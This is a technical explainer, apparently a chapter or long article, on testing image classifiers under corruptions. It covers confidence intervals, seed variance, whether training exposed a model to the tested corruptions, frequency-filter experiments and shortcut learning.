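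Models with higher effective invariance tended to be more accurate. On four of the test sets, the correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), after accuracy was rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%. For greyscale invariance, the correlation was above 0.84 on the three sets shown. On the unusual test sets, plain consistency correlated somewhat less well with accuracy and average confidence much less well, so confidence alone does not explain the result.

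The score needs no labels, so it could help someone choose among models for a new collection of unlabelled images. But a correlation across models does not show that making a model more invariant would make it more accurate. More training data may improve both, and the models trained on extra data did tend to score higher on both. Many of the 150 models are variants of the same few designs, so they are not 150 independent pieces of evidence. Because the models vary so widely in quality, the correlation may help little in choosing between two of similar accuracy. Deng and colleagues expect that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow the trend.

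The correlation also does not identify which features a model uses, because the classifier that relies on the green of the lawn would have high rotation invariance too.

### How uncertain the scores are

A test set is a sample of the images a tester could have used, so measured accuracy varies from sample to sample. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For an accuracy *A* on *n* images, it is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*). At 75% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 2.7 points either way.

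Noise and erasing add another source of chance, because a different grain or patch position may change the prediction. The tester can draw each corruption several times per image, but ten draws on 1,000 images are not 10,000 independent results. Some images are easy in every draw and others hard in every draw. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles the same problem with repeated answers to one question: it resamples whole groups of answers, because treating them as independent understates the error. For images, let *a*ᵢ be the share of draws on which the classifier labels image *i* correctly. The standard error is then

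SE = SD(*a*ᵢ)/√*n*

where SD is the standard deviation across images and *n* is the number of images, not draws. If every image were always right or always wrong, the extra draws would add nothing and the standard error would stay at 1.4 points. Counting 10,000 results would wrongly give 0.4.

Because mCE combines many versions of each photograph, the tester can draw *n* photographs at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each together, and recompute the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval.

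**Training seeds.** A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 networks whose training differed only in the seed. Their accuracy on clean ImageNet images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most strongly pixelated images in ImageNet-C, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of which networks would do well on corrupted images.

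With the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, the sampling error for the pixelated images is about 0.2 points, much less than the variation between seeds. A confidence interval based on images alone is enough for a claim about one trained network, but a claim that one architecture or training method withstands pixelation better needs several training runs of each. With one run of each, two identical methods would typically differ by 3.4 points (2.4 × √2) on this corruption. Averaging five runs of each reduces that to 1.5 points. The tester should report all the runs rather than only the best one, which may have scored highest by chance.

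**Paired comparison.** Two models that label the same images tend to find the same ones hard, and the tester can use this to compare them more precisely. For each image, let *d*ᵢ be model A's score minus model B's, where a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the 95% interval for the mean difference *d̄* as

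*d̄* ± 1.96 × SD(*d*ᵢ)/√*n*

In the invented case, A was right on 75% of the corrupted images and B on 74%. Suppose there were 1,000 images, and that only A was right on 30 of them and only B on 20. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference. Pairing the results image by image reduces it to 0.7. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so A's lead in corruption error could be due to chance. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, it would run from 0.6 to 1.4 points, and the lead would be fairly secure.

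*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers tests of language models, recommends using paired differences where practical because they make the estimate more precise without extra data. In a corruption test, both models should be tested on the same corrupted files, with identical noise and patches. Testers who compare two equally good models on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C should expect about four differences to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

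### Opposite changes behind one average

An average score can be uninformative even when its confidence interval is narrow. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports how training on noisy or adversarial images changed networks' accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Both kinds of training improved accuracy under all types of noise and many types of blur, but reduced it under fog and low contrast.

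The paper's explanation is that both kinds of training make a network rely more on coarse patterns in the image, which makes it less sensitive to noise. But fog affects those coarse patterns, because it mostly changes brightness over large areas.

If error fell by 10 points on three corruptions and rose by 10 points on three others, the plain average would stay the same, although the model's behaviour had changed a great deal. Whether the average rises or falls also depends on how many corruptions of each kind the set contains; ImageNet-C, for example, has three types of noise and one of fog.

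Averaging over whole benchmarks can also hide a loss on one of them. Yang and colleagues added their training method to AugMix, an existing method that mixes altered copies of each training image. This lowered the mCE from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C̄, a set with other corruptions. The mean over four such sets fell from 74.4% to 71.9%, which doesn't show the slight loss on ImageNet-C̄.

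### What a report must contain

A reader should be able to recompute every summary score and check what it leaves out. A report therefore needs:

- the clean accuracy and the accuracy for every corruption and severity, with the number of images
- the actual parameters, the software, the image size and any later compression
- human accuracy at each severity, and the rule for excluding images
- the formula for each summary score, and the baseline model with its errors
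- consistency, if reported, beside accuracy
- the number of random draws per image and of training runs, with the spread between runs
- confidence intervals and how the tester computed them, with paired differences for any comparison between models
- which corruptions or similar alterations the training data contained, as far as anyone knows

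## Checking whether the model met the corruption in training

If a classifier was trained on images with the tested corruption, the test is another held-out test on a familiar kind of image. The classifier can pass it without general features, for example by learning a separate rule for images corrupted in that way. A pass still has practical value if the classifier will be used on such images, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle any other change.

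Rotation and random erasing need particular care because both are common augmentations, which are random changes made to training images. The software library PyTorch offers trained image classifiers for download, and Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) note in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that the best of them were trained with random erasing. These classifiers were also trained with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation or a shift in colour. Testing such a network with erased patches largely repeats its training.

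A model can meet a corruption in training even when the corrupted test files are kept out, because an augmentation can produce much the same damage. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) follows the usual rule of training networks on clean datasets with augmentations and using the corrupted sets only at test time, which leaves this possibility open. How much this matters depends on how much exposure to one alteration affects a model's performance on others.

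### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained nine copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 broad classes. They trained each copy on only one kind of image, such as normal colour photographs, blurred ones or rotated ones. The strength of each distortion varied over the same levels as in the test.

Compared with the network trained on colour photographs, the specialised networks did slightly better on a few unfamiliar distortions and worse on others. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

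Training on more kinds of image did not help with noise left out of training. Two further networks were trained on all but one kind of image, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds they had seen, but only about 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. A tester who tried only the eight familiar kinds would have concluded that these networks were very robust.

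Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks did better on a few distortions that were not in their training data, but their training also lasted 200 passes through the data instead of 100. The researchers thought the longer training might explain most of the gain. A comparison of augmentations should therefore keep the length of training fixed.

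### Augmentations that resemble a corruption

Training with one operation can also expose a model to the effects of another with a different name. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic kind of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which was not used in training any of them. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, clearly beat a network trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did not. This happened because the augmentations overlaid several altered copies of an image, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look like motion blur.

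To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained only with the default augmentation for CIFAR-10. Let *φ*(*x*) be the list of numbers that this network's last hidden layer produces for image *x*. The effect of a transformation *t* is the average change in that list:

*F*(*t*) = mean over images of [*φ*(*t*(*x*)) − *φ*(*x*)]

Let *A* be a large random sample of the augmentations that a training scheme can produce, and let *F̄*(*c*) be the mean effect of corruption *c* over many random draws. The minimal sample distance is then

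MSD(*A*, *c*) = the smallest value of ‖*F*(*a*) − *F̄*(*c*)‖ for any *a* in *A*

where ‖…‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The researchers averaged over 100 images and 100 draws of the corruption, and searched 100,000 augmentations for the closest one.

The distance measure uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because even rare exposure to a corruption can be enough for a network to learn to handle it. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. Their error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero. The distance between the average augmentation and the corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

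The researchers then tried all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (a value of 1 would mean both ranked the 512 schemes in the same order). Some resemblances were unexpected. Solarising, which inverts the bright parts of an image, lowered the distance to impulse noise because both insert bright pixels. For brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.35, so a large distance is weak evidence that those corruptions are unfamiliar to the model.

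An augmentation's name or its appearance to people does not reliably show whether it exposed the model to a given corruption. In this study, training with a sideways shift helped with motion blur. In the 2018 study, training on either of two similar-looking kinds of noise did not help with the other.

### A test set built to be dissimilar

If augmentations work partly by resembling the test, their benefit should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") to find out. They started with 30 new corruptions whose results people could still interpret, and assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. Each candidate had to give a baseline network about the same average error as ImageNet-C, to within one percentage point. Without this condition, a search for distant corruptions would probably have picked the most destructive ones. The researchers ranked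 the corruptions by how much they added to the distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the top ten:

- four kinds of patterned noise (blue, brown, plasma and Perlin)
- two wave patterns (a single frequency and concentric sine waves)
- bright sparkles and inverse sparkles
- a checkerboard that hides parts of the image
- caustic refraction, which distorts the image like light passing through water.

They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 on the two sets, with the improvement over the baseline in brackets.

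| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Default only (baseline) | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of geometric and colour changes) | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly equal on ImageNet-C, but most of Patch Gaussian's benefit disappeared on the new corruptions. The noise it adds in training resembles the noise types in ImageNet-C. AugMix kept more than half of its benefit, perhaps because it uses a wider range of changes. DeepAugment, which alters images by distorting the internal signals of another network, kept a similar share when combined with AugMix. The network in that last row was ready-made and trained with different settings, so its comparison with the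 baseline is less exact.

The new set, ImageNet-C̄, is not simply harder than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested five other networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation. Three did better on the new set, one did about the same, and one was 1.1 points worse.

The remaining improvements depend heavily on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. Blue noise also somewhat resembles impulse noise, and the researchers suspect that their distance measure missed this similarity. ImageNet-C̄ is therefore a useful second test, but some networks may still have trained on corruptions similar to those it contains.

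### Models trained on images from the web

A tester can at least list the augmentations used with a curated collection such as ImageNet. Collections gathered from the web are harder to check because the photographs may already be blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found examples from all four of ImageNet-C's groups. They argue that high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions in training, and that a test for models trained on web images needs distortions too strange to be common online.

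Their benchmark has six such distortions at five strengths, applied to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two seconds to choose a class, and gave 11,400 answers in all. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a very large network whose training included web images, has the highest average in the study's main table. ResNet-50 is a smaller network trained only on ImageNet.

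| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines: redraws the image in short strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Glitched: shifts regions and colour channels sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: lightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
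| Geometric shapes: covers the image with shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers: covers the image with patches of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

EVA-G was about level with people on the first three distortions and far ahead on the other three. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images, close to the best people's scores. In the 2018 study, people were more robust than the networks on nearly every distortion, but Li and colleagues report that the best models now match or outperform people.

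### How new the new distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION. Their search of LAION found examples of blur and compression but did not measure how often they occur.

They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and spread of a network's features in two collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports their ranking of the two sets. But because the measure compares whole collections, the distance could be large even if LAION contained thousands of images resembling a given distortion. Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment showed that a distance between averages can miss such exposure.

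The remaining evidence is how difficult each set is for models. Li and colleagues reason that if models nearly solve one set and struggle with another, the second is probably further from the training data. But a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the information needed for the label. To check for this, they trained one large network further on images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the images still contained much usable information. However, the researchers think the network probably found this information in cues that people do not use.

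Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion in LAION-C so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. Its difficulty is therefore partly a result of this tuning and can't count as independent evidence that the distortions are new to a model. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their new set of corruptions the same baseline error as the old one.

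The human scores also limit what LAION-C can show about features. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest. If people recognise only 29% of such images, many don't meet the usual requirement that a person would still give the original label. Li and colleagues suggest that the models do better here partly because they use the remaining background.

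Some models may also have had related exposure through masked image modelling, in which a network has to fill in hidden parts of an image. EVA and BEiT v2 learned partly this way. The four such networks in the main table scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while no other vision network in it exceeded 24.6%. Li and colleagues mention this training as a possible explanation for high scores on covered images, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two BEiT v2 networks scored under 12% on geometric shapes, which also cover the image.

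Exposure does not seem to account for all of the progress on ImageNet-C either. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put 83% of model pairs in the same order. If high ImageNet-C scores had come only from exposure to ordinary blur and noise, the rankings would probably match much less closely.

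A new distortion may also be unlikely to occur where the classifier is used, as with LAION-C's mosaics of other photographs. Mintun and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagree on whether scores on artificial corruptions predict performance on naturally degraded images, and suggest that they do only when the two kinds of degradation look alike. A blur test is therefore a better guide than LAION-C for a classifier that will be used with a blurry camera, even if it was trained on blur.

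### Recent training methods on several test sets

Researchers now often score a training method on several corruption sets at once, which makes narrow gains easier to see. Siedel and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated images that they had repainted in the style of various paintings. Combined with TrivialAugment, this raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, from 24.7% to 49.3% with the original 15 corruptions and from 31.0% to 44.7% with the dissimilar ones. The gain is large in both cases, but nearly twice as large on the original corruptions. (The figures are for the best of three training runs.)

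Their comparison methods show that even the dissimilar set can resemble what a network saw in training. On CIFAR-10, random erasing improved accuracy by only 1.3 points on the original corruptions but by 7.9 points on the dissimilar ones. A likely reason is that the dissimilar set includes a checkerboard and other patterns that cover parts of the image, as erased patches do. Adding noise to the training as well raised accuracy by a further 12.2 points on the original set and 3.0 on the dissimilar one. The researchers had excluded from training every type of noise in the test sets, so the larger gain probably came from resemblance between different types of noise.

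Yang and colleagues tested their 2026 method, mentioned earlier with AugMix, in eleven setups on ImageNet. The score on ImageNet-C improved in all eleven, but the score on ImageNet-C̄ became slightly worse in four. With a plain ResNet-50, the mean corruption error fell by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 3.9 on ImageNetV2-C, 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄. ImageNetV2-C applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to new photographs, so the similar gains on these two show that the method also helps with new images. The smaller gains on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C̄ suggest that it helps less with new corruptions.

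### A procedure for testers

The following steps reduce the risk of mistaking exposure for general features.

1. List every alteration used in training, with its range of strengths. Include earlier training stages, masking, generated images and any compression of the files. If nobody knows what a downloaded network trained on, record its exposure as "unknown", not as "none".
2. Hold out whole families of corruption. If the test includes Gaussian noise, the training should contain no noise of any kind. The groups by Becker and colleagues are a starting point, but the tester should also look for resemblances between groups, such as overlaid shifts and motion blur. With an already trained network, the only option is to choose test corruptions far from those on the list.
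3. Keep separate families for tuning and for the final test. Mintun and colleagues compare the 15 types in ImageNet-C to a dataset of 15 examples, far too small to use for both. The extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the main ones to serve as an independent check.
4. Search the training images where possible. Finding the corruption settles that there was exposure, but not finding it settles little. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn images shows it, its true share could still be about 0.1% (the 95% upper limit), or 400,000 images in a collection of 400 million.
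5. Where resources allow, train a reference network for equally long on the same images without the augmentations in question.
6. Report seen, similar and unseen corruptions separately.

Suppose the classifier that sorts photographs into ten broad classes was trained with random rotation and erasing, and a reference network was trained with neither. The accuracies below are invented.

| Corruption | Exposure | Classifier | Reference |
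|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | seen | 94% | 85% |
| Erasing, 10% of the area | seen | 93% | 84% |
| Gaussian blur, *b* = 2 | unseen | 81% | 80% |
| Gaussian noise, *σ* = 40 | unseen | 62% | 60% |

The classifier averages 82.5% over all four corruptions, compared with 77.25% for the reference. Most of the gain is on the corruptions seen in training, where it is 9 points, compared with 1.5 on the unseen ones. The classifier's scores alone could not have shown this, because a drop from 93% on erasing to 62% on noise might only mean that noise is harder.

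## What a pass or a failure shows about the learned features

Accuracy on corrupted images measures a classifier's outputs, so tracing a high or low score to particular features takes further evidence. One useful control, as with the retrained VGG-16, is to corrupt the training images too. If a network trained that way does well, lack of information in the corrupted images doesn't explain the original network's failure.

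### Filtering both the training and the test images

Jo and Bengio used this control in 2017 on two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They filtered the images using the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves (low frequencies) carry the large shapes, and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail and sharp edges. They deleted some of the waves and converted the rest back into an image.

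Jo and Bengio made two filtered versions of each collection. The low-pass version keeps only frequencies up to 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, on a scale where the narrowest vertical or horizontal stripes have frequency 16. The random version deletes each frequency with a probability of 10%, using the same random pattern for every image. They judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable, and did not measure human accuracy. They left out MNIST because its digits became hard to recognise after filtering.

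They trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all versions. The table gives the accuracy of their 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, converted from the error rates they report.

| Training images | Clean test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
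| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The largest gap between test sets was 28 points for the network trained on randomly filtered images. The network trained on clean images lost 18 points on the low-pass images. On SVHN, the corresponding gaps were about 8 and 6 points.

The network trained and tested on low-pass images scored 92.9%, about 2 points below the clean score of 94.8%. Lost information therefore explains little of the clean-trained network's 18-point drop on low-pass images. The other 16 points come from which features that network had learned to use.

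Depth made little difference. A 92-layer network trained on clean images lost 20 points on the low-pass images instead of 18, and the largest gap was again 28 points. Jo and Bengio used a single random seed, so the 2-point difference could be due to chance.

Training on all three versions almost closed the gaps, but Jo and Bengio doubt that the network learned more abstract features. They think it more likely became superficially robust to the kinds of image in its training data.

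### Cues that were available but unused

In his 2022 thesis, Modas reports a similar comparison with a stronger filter, which kept only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. He trained three kinds of network on clean CIFAR-10 images and on low-pass filtered ones.

| Network | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, low-pass test | Low-pass training, low-pass test | Low-pass training, clean test |
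|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% | 84.81% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 84.77% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 88.51% | 89.67% |

DenseNet-121 was the most accurate of the three networks on clean images and the least accurate on low-pass filtered ones. Its accuracy fell by 66 points, compared with 28 for VGG-19. All three networks were trained on the same clean images and tested on the same filtered ones, so the size of the drop depends on the network as well as the filter.

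After training on low-pass images, DenseNet-121 labelled 89.67% of clean images correctly. Clean images also contain the coarse cues it had learned, so those cues were available to the network trained on clean images too. But that network labelled only 27.45% of low-pass images correctly. It had not learned to classify images from coarse cues alone, and its training never required this because fine detail was always present as well. When both kinds of cue are present, which ones a network learns depends partly on how simple they are to learn.

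On MNIST, Modas found the same effect with fine detail. LeNet, a small network, scored 44.09% on digits reduced to their high frequencies when it was trained on ordinary digits, and 98.65% when it was trained on the reduced ones. Ordinary digits also contain that fine detail, but the network trained on them made little use of it.

A network can also stop using cues it has learned. Modas trained a DenseNet-121 on low-pass and high-pass versions of CIFAR-10 together, and it reached 86.59% accuracy on the low-pass images and 57.29% on the high-pass ones. He then continued training for 30 passes on only the low-pass images. Accuracy on the high-pass images fell to 10.01%, which is chance level for ten classes. When he added the high-pass images back to the training set, it recovered to 59.11%.

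Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these drops. The three networks trained on low-pass images had no fine detail in their training data, yet they did slightly better on clean images than on low-pass ones. The difference between a clean image and its low-pass copy is the same in both tests, but only the clean-trained networks did worse after the change. Modas attributes this to networks becoming insensitive to frequencies that carried no information in training. The clean-trained networks had learned to respond to fine detail, so removing it changed their decisions.

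Jo and Bengio's results show that networks depend on the frequency content of their training images. They interpret the gaps they measured as evidence that networks learn surface regularities instead of higher-level concepts, but a cue that disappears under a low-pass filter isn't necessarily a surface feature. Fur texture, for example, is fine detail, and it still helps to identify a dog in a sharp photograph from another collection. To show that a cue is a surface feature, one would have to find images in which it is still visible but no longer predicts the label.

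### Other explanations for a failure

Suppose a classifier scores 92% on clean images and 50% on blurred ones. The tester should consider three other explanations before attributing the 42-point drop to the classifier's features. The blur may have destroyed information needed for the label, it may have added unfamiliar patterns, or the last layer may combine good features wrongly.

The last layer of a typical network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a simplified classifier has one coarse feature and one fine feature, and answers "dog" if their sum is above 1 and "cat" otherwise. Both features are 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, so the sums are 1.6 and 0.4 and every answer is right. If a blur sets the fine feature to 0, the sums become 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier labels every animal a cat. The coarse feature still separates dogs from cats, and lowering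 the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would correct every answer.

To check for this, the tester refits only the last layer on blurred training images and tests the result on other blurred images. The tester then retrains the whole network on blurred images to check for lost information. The figures below are invented.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on blurred images | Likely explanation for the gain |
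|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | |
| Last layer refitted | 76% | The existing features were still informative |
| Whole network retrained | 86% | The information was in the images but not in a form the last layer could use |

Refitting the last layer recovers 26 of the 42 points, and retraining the rest of the network recovers another 10. The remaining 6 points are a rough upper limit on the loss due to missing information, since better training might recover some of them too. If retraining had recovered almost nothing, the information might still have been there, because the training itself could have failed. Human accuracy on the blurred images would help to decide whether it was.

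The refitted layer was trained on blurred images, so it may use features that the original layer ignored. Its score therefore shows what can be done with the features, not what the original classifier did with them. Refitting may also help on clean images, so the tester should refit another copy of the last layer on clean images for comparison.

Unfamiliar patterns are harder to isolate. One approach is to compare the network's activations, layer by layer, for each clean image and its corrupted copy. The corruption has probably added something if filters that were inactive on the clean image become active, and removed something if active filters become inactive. Batch-normalisation layers can distort this comparison, so it helps to recompute their statistics on corrupted images first.

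The tester can also remove the same detail in two ways. A filter with a sharp frequency limit leaves faint ripples beside edges, while a Gaussian blur does not. A classifier that fails only on the sharply filtered images is probably reacting to the ripples. Jo and Bengio mention that both of their filters left visible artefacts and some random patterns distorted the colours. These artefacts may partly explain why their clean-trained network lost 6 points on the randomly filtered images, which still had about 90% of their frequencies.

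### Measuring invariance inside the network

A classifier may keep its accuracy under a corruption because its features stay the same, or because its final layers compensate for features that change. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, separate the two cases by splitting the classifier into a feature extractor and the final layers that turn features into class probabilities. If rotating an image leaves its features exactly the same, the prediction must stay the same too. But a stable prediction doesn't prove that the features are invariant, because the final layers can ignore or cancel a change in them.

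To measure invariance, Kvinge and colleagues rotated each image in steps of 45 degrees, which gives eight versions. Let *r*(*x*) be image *x* after rotation *r*, and let *m*(*x*) be the average of the features over the eight versions. Their measure for the features is

*D* = (1/*M*) × mean over images and rotations of ‖*f*₁(*r*(*x*)) − *m*(*x*)‖

where *M* is the average distance between the features of different images. A value of 0 means that rotation never changes the features. Without the division by *M*, a network could appear more invariant simply because all its feature values were small. For the outputs, they used a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

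The features of networks with random, untrained weights changed much more under rotation than those of trained networks, but their outputs changed less. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network hardly responds to its input, so its output is stable whatever the image shows.

How invariant a network's features appear also depends on how the distance between them is measured. The researchers compared ordinary networks, trained on randomly rotated digits, with networks designed to handle rotation. The designed networks' features were more invariant by straight-line distance, but less invariant by a measure that uses only the angle between two lists of features. A report on internal invariance therefore has to name the distance used.

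In the ordinary networks, invariance seemed to arise mainly in the final layers. A prediction can therefore stay correct even when a corruption greatly changes the signals in the early layers. These experiments used small networks and only 50 images per measurement, so the exact values may not carry over to larger classifiers.

### Whether robustness carries over to other classes

If a network has learned features that blur does not change, those features should also help with classes it has never seen blurred. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues tested this prediction in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020). They trained networks on some classes with and without a transformation, and on the remaining classes only without it, then measured accuracy on transformed images from each group. They used 12 transformations on FaceScrub, a set of photographs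 of 388 people in which each person is a class, and four of the 12 on ImageNet.

The networks saw only some classes transformed in training. The more classes they saw transformed, the more accurate they were on transformed images of the remaining classes. The increase was large for blur and similar filters but only a few points for rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, even when the networks had seen almost all the other classes rotated. A network can therefore handle rotated images of the classes it saw rotated in training without having a general way of dealing with rotation.

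When only a few classes appeared transformed in training, the networks labelled transformed images of those classes almost perfectly. They did this through a shortcut, using the transformation itself as a clue to the class. If only a few people in the training set are blurred, for example, blur is good evidence that a photograph shows one of them. The mistakes fit this explanation, because the networks mostly gave transformed images of the other classes a label from the transformed group.

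Zaidi and colleagues also measured the invariance of individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. If a neuron's activity is *a* for the original image and *b* for the transformed one, its invariance is

*h* = 1 − |*b* − *a*| / (*b* + *a*)

For activities of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.86, and for 0.8 and 0.2 it gives 0.4. A neuron that is silent both times also doesn't change, but it contributes nothing to the prediction. The researchers therefore counted only images for which the neuron's activity exceeded 5% or 10% of its maximum, depending on the dataset. When they switched off the inactive neurons to check this choice, accuracy fell by less than 1% overall, but when they switched off the active ones, it was very low.

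Average invariance rose with the number of classes that were transformed in training. It correlated with accuracy on the other classes, but the networks could be accurate on the transformed classes without it. Zaidi and colleagues conclude that invariance drives robustness when many classes are transformed in training. The transfer to the other classes supports this, but more varied training could have improved both invariance and accuracy without one causing the other.

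A tester who trains the classifier can run a similar experiment by blurring the training images of only some classes, then testing the classifier on blurred images from the others. If there are few classes, the tester should also check whether the classifier assigns blurred images mainly to the classes that were blurred in training. The experiment isn't possible with a ready-made network whose training images were blurred in every class.

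### Passing with a shortcut

A pass can also be misleading if the classifier saw the corruption in training, or if a surface feature, such as the green of the lawn, survives it. In a 2020 article on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a classifier could learn by which images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others work on those images but fail on new images of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both but fail when conditions change, while the intended rule still works.

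Corruptions are only one way to change the test conditions, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass them. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which the training images show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A rule based only on location would still work under moderate blur and noise. It would also work after a rotation by 180 degrees, which moves each star to the opposite corner, where other stars appeared in training. But a rotation by 90 degrees would swap the stars' corners with the moons', and the rule would get every image wrong.

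Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Moderate noise could leave such a token visible, so the classifier might well pass a noise test. Scans from new hospitals revealed the problem because the link between the token and the disease did not hold there.

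Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result equally well. One check they recommend is how well a model can do without the intended features. For the photographs of dogs, a tester could cover every animal completely and train a second classifier on the backgrounds. If the second classifier scored 80% on blurred backgrounds, a score of 85% by the main classifier on blurred photographs would be weak evidence that it recognises dogs, because it might be recognising lawns instead.

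Another suggested test puts two cues in conflict. When shown an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture, standard networks of the time classified it as an elephant. Unlike blurring, which removes a cue, this test keeps both cues visible and shows which one determines the classification.

### Ignoring changes that alter the label

Corruption tests reward a classifier for giving the same answer when an image changes. A classifier can take this too far and keep its answer even when the object itself has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for image *x* and *y*(*x*) the correct one. An invariance-based adversarial example is a changed image *x*′ for which

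*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) but *y*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*)

A label-invariant corruption does the opposite: it keeps *y* the same and tests whether *f* changes.

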